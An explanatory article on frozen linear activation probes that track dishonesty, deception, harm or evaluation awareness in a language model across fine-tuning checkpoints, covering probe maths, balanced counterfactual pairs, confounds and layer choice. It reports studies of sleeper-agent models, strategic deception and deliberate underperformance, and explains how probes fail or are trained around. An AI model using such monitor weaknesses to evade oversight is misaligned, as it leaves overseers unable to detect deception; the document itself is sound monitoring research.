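# Frozen activation probes as fixed evaluators of a language model during fine-tuning

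## What a frozen probe is and why it is fitted before training

A frozen activation probe is a small classifier that researchers use to track one property of a language model, such as dishonesty or harmfulness, during further training. Before that training begins, they fit the classifier to the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They then apply the classifier unchanged to each later version of the model, and can compare its readings with what the model writes.

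### Activations, checkpoints and the score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies models whose activations have 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, and passes the sum to the next layer. Most probes take the residual stream as input.

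Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It adjusts the model's weights so that its answers become more like example answers or, in reinforcement learning, more like answers that earn a reward. Developers save copies of the model during fine-tuning, called checkpoints. The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Because the weights differ between checkpoints, the same sentence produces somewhat different activations in each.

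A linear probe turns an activation h into one score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a fixed offset. To find them, a researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs the model over both groups, records the activations at a chosen layer, and searches for the w and b that best separate the groups. Logistic regression is the usual method. A simpler one uses the difference between the two groups' mean activations as w. The word "freeze" can confuse newcomers because it is also used for the model. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a teaching page on interpretability, tells students to freeze the model while they train the probe. A frozen probe is one whose w and b stay fixed while the model continues to change.

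The probe also includes any rescaling of its inputs. Researchers usually subtract each coordinate's mean over the fitting examples and divide by its standard deviation. Tsatsos kept the old model's means and standard deviations when applying a probe to that model's successor. Researchers must also choose a rule for combining many tokens into one score. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) score every token of a response and average the scores, while Tsatsos averages the activations of a prompt's last eight tokens and scores the average.

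As an invented example, suppose activations had only two coordinates and fitting gave w = (2, 1) and b = −5. The score would then be s = 2h₁ + h₂ − 5.

| Example | Label | Activation | Score | Score after adding 2 to h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dishonest | (4, 1) | 4 | 8 |
| B | dishonest | (3, 2) | 3 | 7 |
| C | dishonest | (1, 4) | 1 | 5 |
| D | honest | (3, 1) | 2 | 6 |
| E | honest | (1, 1) | −2 | 2 |
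| F | honest | (0, 2) | −3 | 1 |

Turning the score into a yes or no requires a cutoff, above which the property counts as present. With a cutoff of 0, the probe classifies five of the six starting examples correctly and wrongly flags D. The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The table has nine pairs of one dishonest and one honest example. The dishonest example scores higher in every pair except C against D, which gives an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89.

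The last column shows the scores if fine-tuning added 2 to the first coordinate of every activation. Every score rises by 4. The order stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but all the scores are now above 0, so the probe classifies all six examples as dishonest. A shift at right angles to w doesn't change the scores. For example, a shift of (1, −2) would have left them all the same, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.

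Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) observed the first of these patterns in *Honesty Is a Race*, where they applied a probe fitted before reinforcement learning to ten models that the training had taught to bluff. The probe still ranked the two classes with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its original cutoff misclassified 55 to 98% of one class. Reporting only one of these two figures would be badly misleading.

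### Origins

Tsatsos credits the basic recipe (choose a layer, record its activations, train an ordinary linear classifier on them) to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's 2016 paper *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Safety researchers took it up some years later. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier with several layers, rather than a linear one, to tell true statements from false ones using activations, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that plain differences of means also worked well for this. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used simple probes to catch "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then studied strategic deception, in which a model tries to create false beliefs to reach a goal. Most of this work fitted and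 tested a probe on the same model. The practice of keeping a probe unchanged through further training grew out of several of these lines of research and has no single founding paper.

### The case for fitting first

If a dishonesty score rises between two checkpoints and w and b were the same at both, the rise came from the model's activations. If the researcher refitted the probe in between, the rise could have come from the model, the new probe, or both. Refitting can also hide a real change. In the table above, refitting the probe on the shifted activations would lower the offset from −5 to −9, and the probe would again classify five of six examples correctly, so the results would no longer show the shift. This is useful when the shift is a nuisance. In Bottman and Oblomkov's models, though, the scores that crossed the old cutoff belonged to the class of problems on which the models had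 begun to give the false answer, and a refitted cutoff would probably have hidden that change.

A second reason to fit the probe before training is to keep the researcher from choosing it after seeing the results. What a probe measures as "dishonesty" depends on the choice of examples, layer, tokens and cutoff. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues moved their probe two layers deeper, it still separated honest from deceptive responses reasonably well, but the share of deceptive responses above their chosen cutoff fell to nearly zero on two of the test sets. For one of Tsatsos's models, the selection rule picked layers ranging from 12 to 23, depending on which prompts were in the fitting set. Someone who makes such choices after seeing the trained model can unintentionally favor the version of the property that shows the hoped-for result. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*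 (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) leaves out an older plot because its layer choice had used test accuracy. Fitting before training prevents this, much as registering a clinical trial's outcome measure does, but only if the researcher commits to one probe. A researcher who fits forty probes in advance and chooses among them later can still pick the one that shows the hoped-for result.

Third, a probe fitted later measures something different. Ravulapalli and Chadha call a probe frozen if they fit it once and apply it unchanged, and refit if they fit it anew at each checkpoint. High accuracy from a refit probe means that some linear classifier can still find the property in the activations. It does not show whether the original probe still works or how much of the property there is. A model could become far more dishonest while refit probes separated honest from dishonest examples just as well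 as before.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a five-level scale of how much of the original monitor may change. The first level reuses the original direction. The second allows a new linear probe at the same layer, the third a nonlinear probe, the fourth a different layer, and the fifth a different model. If the original direction fails but a new linear probe at the same layer succeeds, the information is still there but the original direction no longer detects it.

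A frozen probe can become less accurate during training because the model changes and the probe does not. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured this on public checkpoints from a run that rewarded a model for writing code, using a probe that recovered which item a prompt had paired with which name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the run, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Roughly half of the frozen probe's drop therefore comes from holding it fixed, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the overall decline is due to activations rotating and how much to information disappearing.

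Other measurements of how much accuracy a frozen probe loses disagree widely. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen safety probes on two models after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations of model, property, layer and fitting run. Tsatsos, working with four model families and heavier kinds of fine-tuning, saw changes of only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. Because it isn't safe to assume that a probe will hold up, it is sensible to run a refit probe beside the frozen one. If both stay accurate, the frozen probe's readings deserve some trust, but if only the frozen one fails, the likely cause is drift (the change in a model's activations on the same text).

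### Measuring, steering and training with one direction

The weight vector w defines a direction in activation space, which researchers use in three ways. They can compute the score as a measurement, which leaves the model unchanged. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs, which changes its output but not its weights. They can also train the model by including the score in the training objective, which changes the weights. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) lists the forms this training has taken: a penalty in the loss, a reward, or a label marking the better of two answers.

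A direction that measures a property well is only weak evidence that steering along it will work. Fel and colleagues point out that the direction which best detects a property can differ from the direction along which activations move when the property changes. A classifier can give a large weight to a coordinate that contains only noise, because subtracting it removes noise from the score, but pushing the model along that coordinate would do nothing useful. A probe can also detect information the model doesn't use. Bau Lab gives the example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, although the model very likely makes no use of vowel counts.

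The third use also undermines the first. Once the score is part of the objective, training can lower it without changing the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that this happened quickly with frozen probes. A researcher who wants an independent measurement therefore can't use the direction in training.

### Judging the output instead

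Alternatives to a probe include having a second language model grade the responses, or running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Both have an advantage over probes. Duan notes that classifiers that work on text are easier to reuse across models, whereas a probe depends on the internal geometry of one particular checkpoint. Probes often rely on model graders too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had GPT-4o grade most of their test responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and revised the grading instructions until the grades looked right, so any remaining errors in the grades affected the results reported for the probe.

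A judge that receives only the response can miss deception in a response that reads as honest. This is the main argument for examining the model's activations, but so far the evidence for it is limited. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the deception in their experiments was generally obvious to anyone who read the whole transcript, so their results do not show that a probe can catch deception a careful judge would miss.

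A low benchmark score doesn't show whether a model is unable to answer or is deliberately underperforming. The same researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B to give deliberately wrong answers to questions with potential for misuse, and their probe separated these responses from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.983. This result is encouraging, but the model was following explicit instructions to underperform, and the two groups of questions differed in subject as well as in honesty.

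A linear probe at one layer will miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly or elsewhere, and it can also respond to a related property instead of the intended one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored honest responses in their test scenarios well above ordinary chat, often above the cutoff they had set to flag only 1% of such chat. They suspect that the probe responds partly to whether a situation involves deception, even when the model is honest. They had fitted it on pairs of prompts that told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and a classifier can tell such prompts apart without distinguishing the intention to deceive from the topic of deception.

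## Writing balanced counterfactual pairs

A probe picks up whatever separates its two groups of fitting examples. If the dishonest examples are also longer, or all come from one dataset, the probe can rely on length or origin and still score very well. This matters especially for a frozen probe because fine-tuning often changes the length and format of a model's answers, and a probe that partly measures format will register that as a change in behaviour. The usual protection is to use counterfactual pairs, in which the two examples differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible.

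### From a behaviour to labelled examples

Writing balanced pairs starts with a definition that settles borderline cases. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count this as a lie because they define lying as contradicting what the model's default assistant persona believes. To identify those beliefs, they sampled five answers to each question under an ordinary assistant prompt, and dropped questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. A researcher who defines lying as an attempt to mislead might not label the flat-earth answer a lie.

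The researcher then writes prompts that leave room for either behaviour, varying the topic and phrasing. Each prompt gets two completions, one with the property and one without. The model can generate the completions, or the researcher can write them and insert them as if the model had produced them (prefilling). Prefilling gives exact control over the wording, but the model might almost never write one of the two completions itself, and the probe can then learn to separate likely from unlikely text. This problem can remain even when the model writes both. When Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer once as an assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, the honest answer was the more likely text in about 83% of pairs.

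The next step is to balance the pairs so that length, format, topic and source have the same distribution under both labels. Pairing mostly balances topic, but length and format take deliberate matching, for example by writing both completions as one sentence of about ten words. Source is easy to overlook. If people wrote the honest completions and a language model wrote the dishonest ones, the probe may learn to detect authorship instead of honesty. *CG-Probes* (2026), which fits probes to vectors computed from patients' questions, describes a further precaution of using different model families to generate training data and to select evaluation data.

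The negatives should include examples that resemble the behaviour without being instances of it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied sycophancy with prompts in which a professor states a belief and asks for the assistant's view. A reply is sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief. In 29% of the negatives the professor is right and the assistant agrees, so a probe that only detects agreement will misclassify them. However, every sycophantic reply in this data is false and every negative is true, so a probe that detects false statements would classify every example correctly. Ruling out such a probe would require negatives in which the assistant contradicts the professor and is wrong.

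### The crossed set

Even with careful pairs, a word can go with one label across the dataset. If "4" is always the right answer and "6" always the wrong one, the digit is enough. A crossed set prevents this by having every prompt and every completion appear equally often under both labels. The smallest example has two prompts and two completions, with correctness as the label:

| Prompt | Completion "4" | Completion "6" |
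|---|---|---|
| "2+2=" | correct | wrong |
| "3+3=" | wrong | correct |

Suppose the activation at the completion contained nothing about how prompt and completion fit together. It would then be a prompt part plus a completion part. Write p₂ and p₃ for the parts that come from "2+2=" and "3+3=", and c₄ and c₆ for those that come from "4" and "6". The class means are:

mean of correct = ½[(p₂ + c₄) + (p₃ + c₆)]

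mean of wrong = ½[(p₂ + c₆) + (p₃ + c₄)]

Both means equal ½(p₂ + p₃ + c₄ + c₆). Their difference is zero, so a probe built from it has no direction.

Logistic regression can still return some nonzero w, but it can't rank the classes. Let P = w · (p₂ − p₃) be the amount by which the score favours the first prompt, and C = w · (c₄ − c₆) the amount by which it favours "4". The AUROC within the square depends on four comparisons:

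| Correct example | Wrong example | Correct score minus wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| 2+2=4 | 2+2=6 | C |
| 2+2=4 | 3+3=4 | P |
| 3+3=6 | 2+2=6 | −P |
| 3+3=6 | 3+3=4 | −C |

For any values of P and C, each correct comparison is paired with an incorrect one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A probe can have above-chance accuracy without any information about correctness. Suppose "2+2=" and "4" each add 1 to the score, and the other prompt and completion add 0. The scores are then 2 for "2+2=4", 1 for each wrong equation and 0 for "3+3=6", so a cutoff of 1.5 classifies three of the four correctly. No cutoff can classify all four correctly, because when scores add in this way, the two correct equations always have the same total as the two wrong ones. An accuracy of 75% on a crossed set is therefore unimpressive, and AUROC is the better measure. The researcher should compute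 it within each square and then average, since comparisons between different squares don't cancel in this way.

The probe can do better than 0.5 only if the activation has a third part that depends on the combination of prompt and completion. If i₂₄ is that part for "2+2=4", and so on, the difference of means becomes ½(i₂₄ + i₃₆ − i₂₆ − i₃₄), because the separate prompt and completion parts cancel. A transformer can compute such a part because its attention layers bring information from earlier tokens into later ones. Activations at the prompt tokens can't depend on the completion, which comes later, so the probe has to read activations at the completion or after it.

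Crossing doesn't establish that the combination part is about correctness, because it could also reflect how likely the text is. "2+2=4" is both truer and likelier than "2+2=6". To separate the two, Von Klinski and colleagues added "forced-opposite" questions. In one, a system prompt (an instruction that sets up the conversation) tells the model always to answer "No", the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and the researchers prefill both "Yes" and "No". The true answer now disobeys the instruction, and the models put more than 99% of the probability for the two answers on the false one. The researchers mixed these questions with plain statements crossed with negation. The statement that Krasnodar is in Russia is true and becomes false with "not", while the statement that it is in South Africa is false and becomes true with "not", so the word "not" doesn't predict the label.

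In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) similarly paired both harmful and safe statements with each of the answers "Yes" and "No". Accepting a safe statement and rejecting its harmful counterpart should then give similar scores. Some of their pairs make a harmful statement safe by inserting "not". Because the extra word is itself a cue, they also ran a control that replaced "not" with a meaningless token. In this control, scores got worse for the models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, which suggests that the negation itself mattered in those models, not just the extra word.

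### Splitting by template family

Researchers have to test the probe on examples it wasn't fitted to, but a random split by row separates the two sets poorly, since it can put "2+2=4" in the fitting data and "2+2=6" in the test data. In a crossed set, this can even produce results below chance. If activations are purely additive and the probe classifies three cells of a square correctly, it must get the fourth wrong. For example, the score of "3+3=6" equals the sum of the two wrong equations' scores minus the score of "2+2=4", so it is lower than the score of either wrong equation. Researchers should therefore keep each square on one side of the split, and do the same for each template family, meaning all the examples built on one sentence pattern.

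*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) combines sentence frames with professions, traits and activities to make 340 contexts. Each context yields a pair that differs in one marker, such as "man" or "woman". The data splits keep each context, and therefore both members of its pair, on one side. The same frame can still appear on the other side with a different profession, so a stricter split would hold out whole frames. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) holds out one pair of topics at a time so that a probe can't succeed by memorising their vocabulary. For a frozen probe, the held-out frames or topics should also be absent from the fine-tuning data.

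### Traits that can't be crossed

Crossing works when the label depends on how two parts fit together. It mostly doesn't work for formality, politeness and sentiment, because these depend on the wording itself. For example, changing the prompt will rarely make a polite sentence rude.

Pairs for such traits often differ in other ways too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter, so the addressee and medium change along with the formality. Pairs for high stakes have a similar problem. Bajwa and Poesio give a pair in which one user wants help designing a park, while the other wants to assess the risk of a dam failing and adds a reminder that lives are at stake. A probe could do well on such data by detecting urgent vocabulary.

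At best, a researcher can keep the prompt fixed, rewrite the same message in both styles, and vary the vocabulary across template families so that no single word marks the trait in all of them. Characteristic words, punctuation and sentence rhythm will remain as cues. These cues may be acceptable for formality, since contractions and slang are part of what makes writing informal. But they make it harder to argue that the probe detects anything a text classifier would miss.

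### Varying the prompt, the completion or an instruction

In a pair that varies the prompt, the completion stays the same and the label depends on the circumstances the prompt describes. One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets, AI Liar, has 27 scenarios of this kind. The question and the assistant's answer are identical in both versions, and only the information in the system prompt makes the answer honest or deceptive. The probe reads the answer's tokens, so it has to detect a trace that this information left in them, but any other difference between the two prompts also leaves a trace there.

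When the two halves of a pair share a prompt and differ only in the completion, a probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. Bajwa and Poesio's other deception test set, Roleplaying, gives each of 371 scenarios one honest and one deceptive answer. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used the same approach for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. They asked a model whether it knew it was undergoing an evaluation, and compared activations for the answers "(A)" and "(B)". They balanced A and B across the training data so that the letter alone wouldn't reveal the label. A probe trained on such pairs learns a property of the answer given the prompt, which could be deception but could also be falsehood or low likelihood.

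The third kind, a special case of varying the prompt, varies an instruction to behave badly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe relied on it. In Bajwa and Poesio's version, a system prompt describes the assistant as honest or deceptive, and both versions continue with the same true fact, minus its last five words. The probe reads activations only from the truncated fact, but the earlier tokens that name the label still influence those activations. A probe fitted this way may therefore learn to detect an instruction to deceive rather than the model's decision to deceive. This is a serious limitation for a frozen probe, since the worry is usually that training will produce a model that deceives without being told to.

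A probe's performance depends heavily on the wording of the instruction pair. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. With the pair that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, on the known-facts part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. With a pair about dishonesty under pressure, it scored 0.697, though the researchers chose that pair after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the large effect of the instruction pair as a sign that the probes capture intent, but the same effect would also be expected if the probes mainly recognised the kind of instruction.

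Von Klinski and colleagues tested these possibilities with Llama 3.3 70B. In their first test, they paired true answers with an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones with a persona prompt, so the system prompt alone was enough to predict the label. In the second, they placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In the third, they checked for confusion between truth and obedience. The correct sum broke a formatting rule, for example by using round brackets where the prompt required square ones, and the wrong sum followed it. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

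| Data used to fit the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructed honest or deceptive answers, read at the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Same prompt, truthful or dishonest reply | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
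| True and false statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Both probes fitted with instructions fell below chance when the prompt was the same for true and false answers. Those fitted on varying completions still worked in that case, but failed the obedience test even more badly. So varying the completion removes one cue but leaves another. The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the forced-opposite questions to remove the remaining cue. That probe's result under the persona prompt is better evidence, since none of the fitting data contained personas.

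I'd be wary of treating even that probe as finished, and so are its makers, who expect further confounders.

### Checking the pairs against text alone

A text-only baseline tests how well a classifier can predict the label without the model's activations. The researcher counts the words and short word sequences in each example, fits a simple classifier to the counts using the same labels and splits as the probe, and reports both results. On a properly crossed set, a classifier that counts only single words should score 0.5 within each square, for the reason given above. A classifier that also counts longer sequences can memorise combinations of prompt and completion, because a sequence can span the end of one and the start of the other. This is another reason to split by family.

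*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why this check matters. It examined probes fitted on public datasets to separate malicious requests from benign ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test examples from the same datasets, but a simple naive Bayes classifier given only counts of words and short word sequences reached 84 to 100%, mostly above 95%. The malicious and benign datasets differed so much in wording that high accuracy was little evidence that the probes detected harm. The probes' accuracy ranged from 0 to 43% on malicious datasets they hadn't been fitted to.

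A text baseline can do as well as a probe even if the two use different cues. To test which cues their probes used, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious request while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these harmless requests correctly and labeled the rest malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. These results are strong evidence that the probes depended on the way people phrase malicious requests. The obvious remedy is to include harmless requests with the same structure as negatives in the fitting data.

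Some cues, such as prompt length, need their own baselines. Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that used only the number of special characters. Neither cue alone explains the probe's performance, but vocabulary or layout still might.

*CG-Probes* adds a test of the probe itself. The test compares how far the score moves when a question's label changes but its topic doesn't with how far it moves when only the phrasing changes. For two properties, changing the label moved the score 3.7 and 6.2 times as far as rephrasing did. *CG-Probes* also refits the probes on randomly shuffled labels, after which performance drops to chance. Shuffling can catch a faulty split, but it can't reveal a confounder, because it also breaks the link between the label and the confounder.

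### When benchmark format passes for evaluation

Studies of evaluation awareness often compare benchmark questions with real user prompts. Benchmarks tend to use rigid layouts such as multiple choice, and users mostly don't. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions |
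| Casual format | Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | User prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chats |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user prompts. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user prompts for each bin, which left 1,076 examples of each. This matched the lengths in the standard comparison, but the casual evaluation prompts were still shorter and the rewritten prompts slightly longer.

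She then fitted logistic regression probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. Single-contrast training used only benchmark questions and casual user prompts, so format and context went together. Decorrelated training used all four cells. At layer 24, the probes classified these shares of prompts as evaluation:

| Training | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation | Casual user prompts | Rewritten user prompts |
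|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Decorrelated | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The single-contrast probe followed format in all four cells. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formal language. Devbunova also found that some rewrites contained answers the rewriting model had filled in by accident. After she removed them, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the single-contrast probe flagged rose from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the accidental answers had been hiding some of the probe's dependence on format.

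The evidence that single-contrast training fails is convincing, but the success of decorrelated training is harder to judge because Devbunova tested the two probes differently. The single-contrast probe was tested on kinds of prompt absent from its training data, and the decorrelated probe on a held-out 20% of its own dataset. Source also still correlated with the label, since every deployment prompt began as a ShareGPT chat and no evaluation prompt did. A probe that detected the typical content of each dataset could have produced the same figures. A fairer test would use evaluation and deployment prompts from sources that neither probe was trained on.

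### A design with sixteen pairs

A probe can be built from a few carefully matched pairs. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs from earlier work by Tim Hua and colleagues. The two versions in each pair share a task but frame it differently. For example, one tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At every layer, they used the difference between the two versions' mean activations at the last token as the probe's direction.

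They applied it to six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using real chats from WildChat and prompts from MASK. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, but it fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. For one model, the last-token reading stayed near chance after the first few layers.

Sixteen pairs are quick to write, and one person can check every word. If the pairs vary independently, averaging 16 of them cuts the random part of the difference to a quarter of that for a single pair, but it doesn't remove the effect of a cue that the pairs share. In the example above, "real user" and "AI evaluator" differ both in whether the other party is human and in whether a test is under way. Adding a human evaluator and an AI user would separate these two differences.

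As Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, the test data has a related weakness because MASK and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the matched pairs make it unlikely that the direction depends on such features. This is reasonable, but Devbunova's results show how strongly layout can affect activations, and layout could account for much of an AUROC a little above 0.7. Crossing format with context in the test set would address this concern more directly than matching the pairs alone.

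## Fitting, testing and freezing the probe

One set of balanced pairs can produce thousands of different probes, because the researcher also has to choose a layer, the tokens to read, a way of rescaling the activations and a method for finding w and b. Two probes that do equally well on the fitting data can give very different readings on other data. The researcher makes these choices on the starting model, tests the probe on data it hasn't seen, and freezes it only if it passes.

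### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC on held-out validation examples. This works poorly when the validation examples are too easy. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer that reached the best validation score. For two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, this gave layers 4 and 5, perhaps because the cues in their simple fitting data are detectable that early. Choosing by performance on a separate set of role-play lies gave layers 22 and 36 instead.

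*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) fitted probes to four sizes of the Gemma 3 model, using answers given under honest or deceptive system prompts. The best layer's AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size, but its position was very uncertain. Resampling the data for the largest model gave a 95% interval for the best layer of 9 to 61, out of 62 layers. If dozens of layers score close to 1, which one scores highest is largely a matter of chance.

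The choice of layer still matters on other data. At layer 27 of the largest model, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.485 on answers in four unfamiliar styles, such as slang and sarcasm. In a later experiment, Kumar reselected the layer and got 34. A probe fitted there on the same plain data averaged 0.921 on the same styles, and adding examples in four other styles to the fitting data raised this to 0.983. By these figures, most of the improvement came with the change of layer, though Kumar presents it as a benefit of varied fitting data.

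It's therefore better to select the layer using held-out formats, and to prefer one whose neighbouring layers perform about as well. The researcher also has to repeat the search for each property and model. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) located the layer at which the average score of positive examples rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, it was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness.

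### Choosing the tokens

A probe that reads the last token of the prompt measures the model's state before it answers. Kumar used the last token of the completion because it comes after the model has committed to an answer. Von Klinski and colleagues read the marker that ends the assistant's turn, which is the same in every example, so its identity can't reveal the label.

Reading every token uses more of the completion but also exposes the probe to more of its wording. With instruction pairs, researchers drop the last five tokens of each statement. Natarajan and colleagues explain that the statement then stops before it becomes clearly true or false, so the probe can't rely on its truth. Researchers can also ask the model afterwards whether it lied and read the activation at its answer. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fit their probe on conversations that include this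 question.

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the average gives the same number as scoring each of the T tokens and averaging the scores:

w · [(h₁ + … + h_T)/T] + b = [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · h_T + b)]/T

The subscripts number the tokens. The equality fails if the researcher converts scores to probabilities before averaging, or takes the highest score instead of the average. When fitting the probe, treating every token as a separate example gives a response of 200 tokens twenty times the influence of one with ten, whereas averaging first gives them equal influence.

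The average score also depends on the length of the response. Suppose a lie raises the scores of ten tokens by 4 each. The average rises by 2 in a response of 20 tokens and by 0.2 in one of 200 tokens. If fine-tuning makes a model's responses longer, the probe's average can therefore fall even if the model lies just as often.

An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows how much the token rule can matter. A researcher fitted one probe to activations averaged over whole role-play responses and another to the average over their last four tokens. The test set was 912 honest or deliberately wrong responses to multiple-choice questions, written by another model. The researcher scored each response as written, then replaced it with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer and scored it again. The figures are AUROCs for ranking deceptive responses above honest ones.

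| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised one AUROC and lowered the other, and the two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The researcher had chosen the four-token window on other models and fixed the main comparison before running this model, so the gap can't be the result of searching for a striking result.

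Three of the four values are below 0.5, so neither rule produced a good detector. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning the labels were based on, and a classifier given only the name of each question's source dataset reached 0.946. These problems make it hard to tell what either probe measured. Even so, the results show that a change in answer format can raise or lower a frozen probe's reading, depending on which tokens the researcher averages.

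### Standardisation and regularisation

Standardisation rescales each coordinate before fitting:

zⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j over the fitting examples. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) notes that the residual stream contains a few very large activations. Without rescaling, the coordinates with these activations can dominate the fit.

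A score of w · z + b on the standardized activations z is the same as a score on the raw activations with weights wⱼ/σⱼ and offset b − Σ wⱼμⱼ/σⱼ. Recomputing μ and σ at a later checkpoint therefore changes the probe, even if w and b stay the same, and the new means would subtract any uniform shift that training caused. Scaling each activation vector to length 1, as the token-averaging experiment did, instead discards changes in the vector's length.

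Probes need regularisation, which penalises large weights, because they have so many weights. Kumar fitted each probe to 1,200 examples, while the activations of the largest Gemma model have 5,376 coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the fitting data is no evidence that a probe works.

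Kumar chose among four penalty strengths by three-fold cross-validation, which fits the probe on two thirds of the data, tests it on the remaining third, and repeats until each third has been used for testing. Each template family should stay within one third, because otherwise the procedure will favour a weak penalty that lets the probe memorise templates.

### Logistic regression and difference of means

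Let y be 1 for examples with the property and 0 for those without it. Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

and finds the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum over the n examples is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probability. The last term is the penalty, with strength λ.

The difference of class means needs no search. If m₁ is the mean activation of the positive examples and m₀ that of the negatives, then

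w = m₁ − m₀ and b = −½ w · (m₁ + m₀)

This offset puts a score of 0 halfway between the two means.

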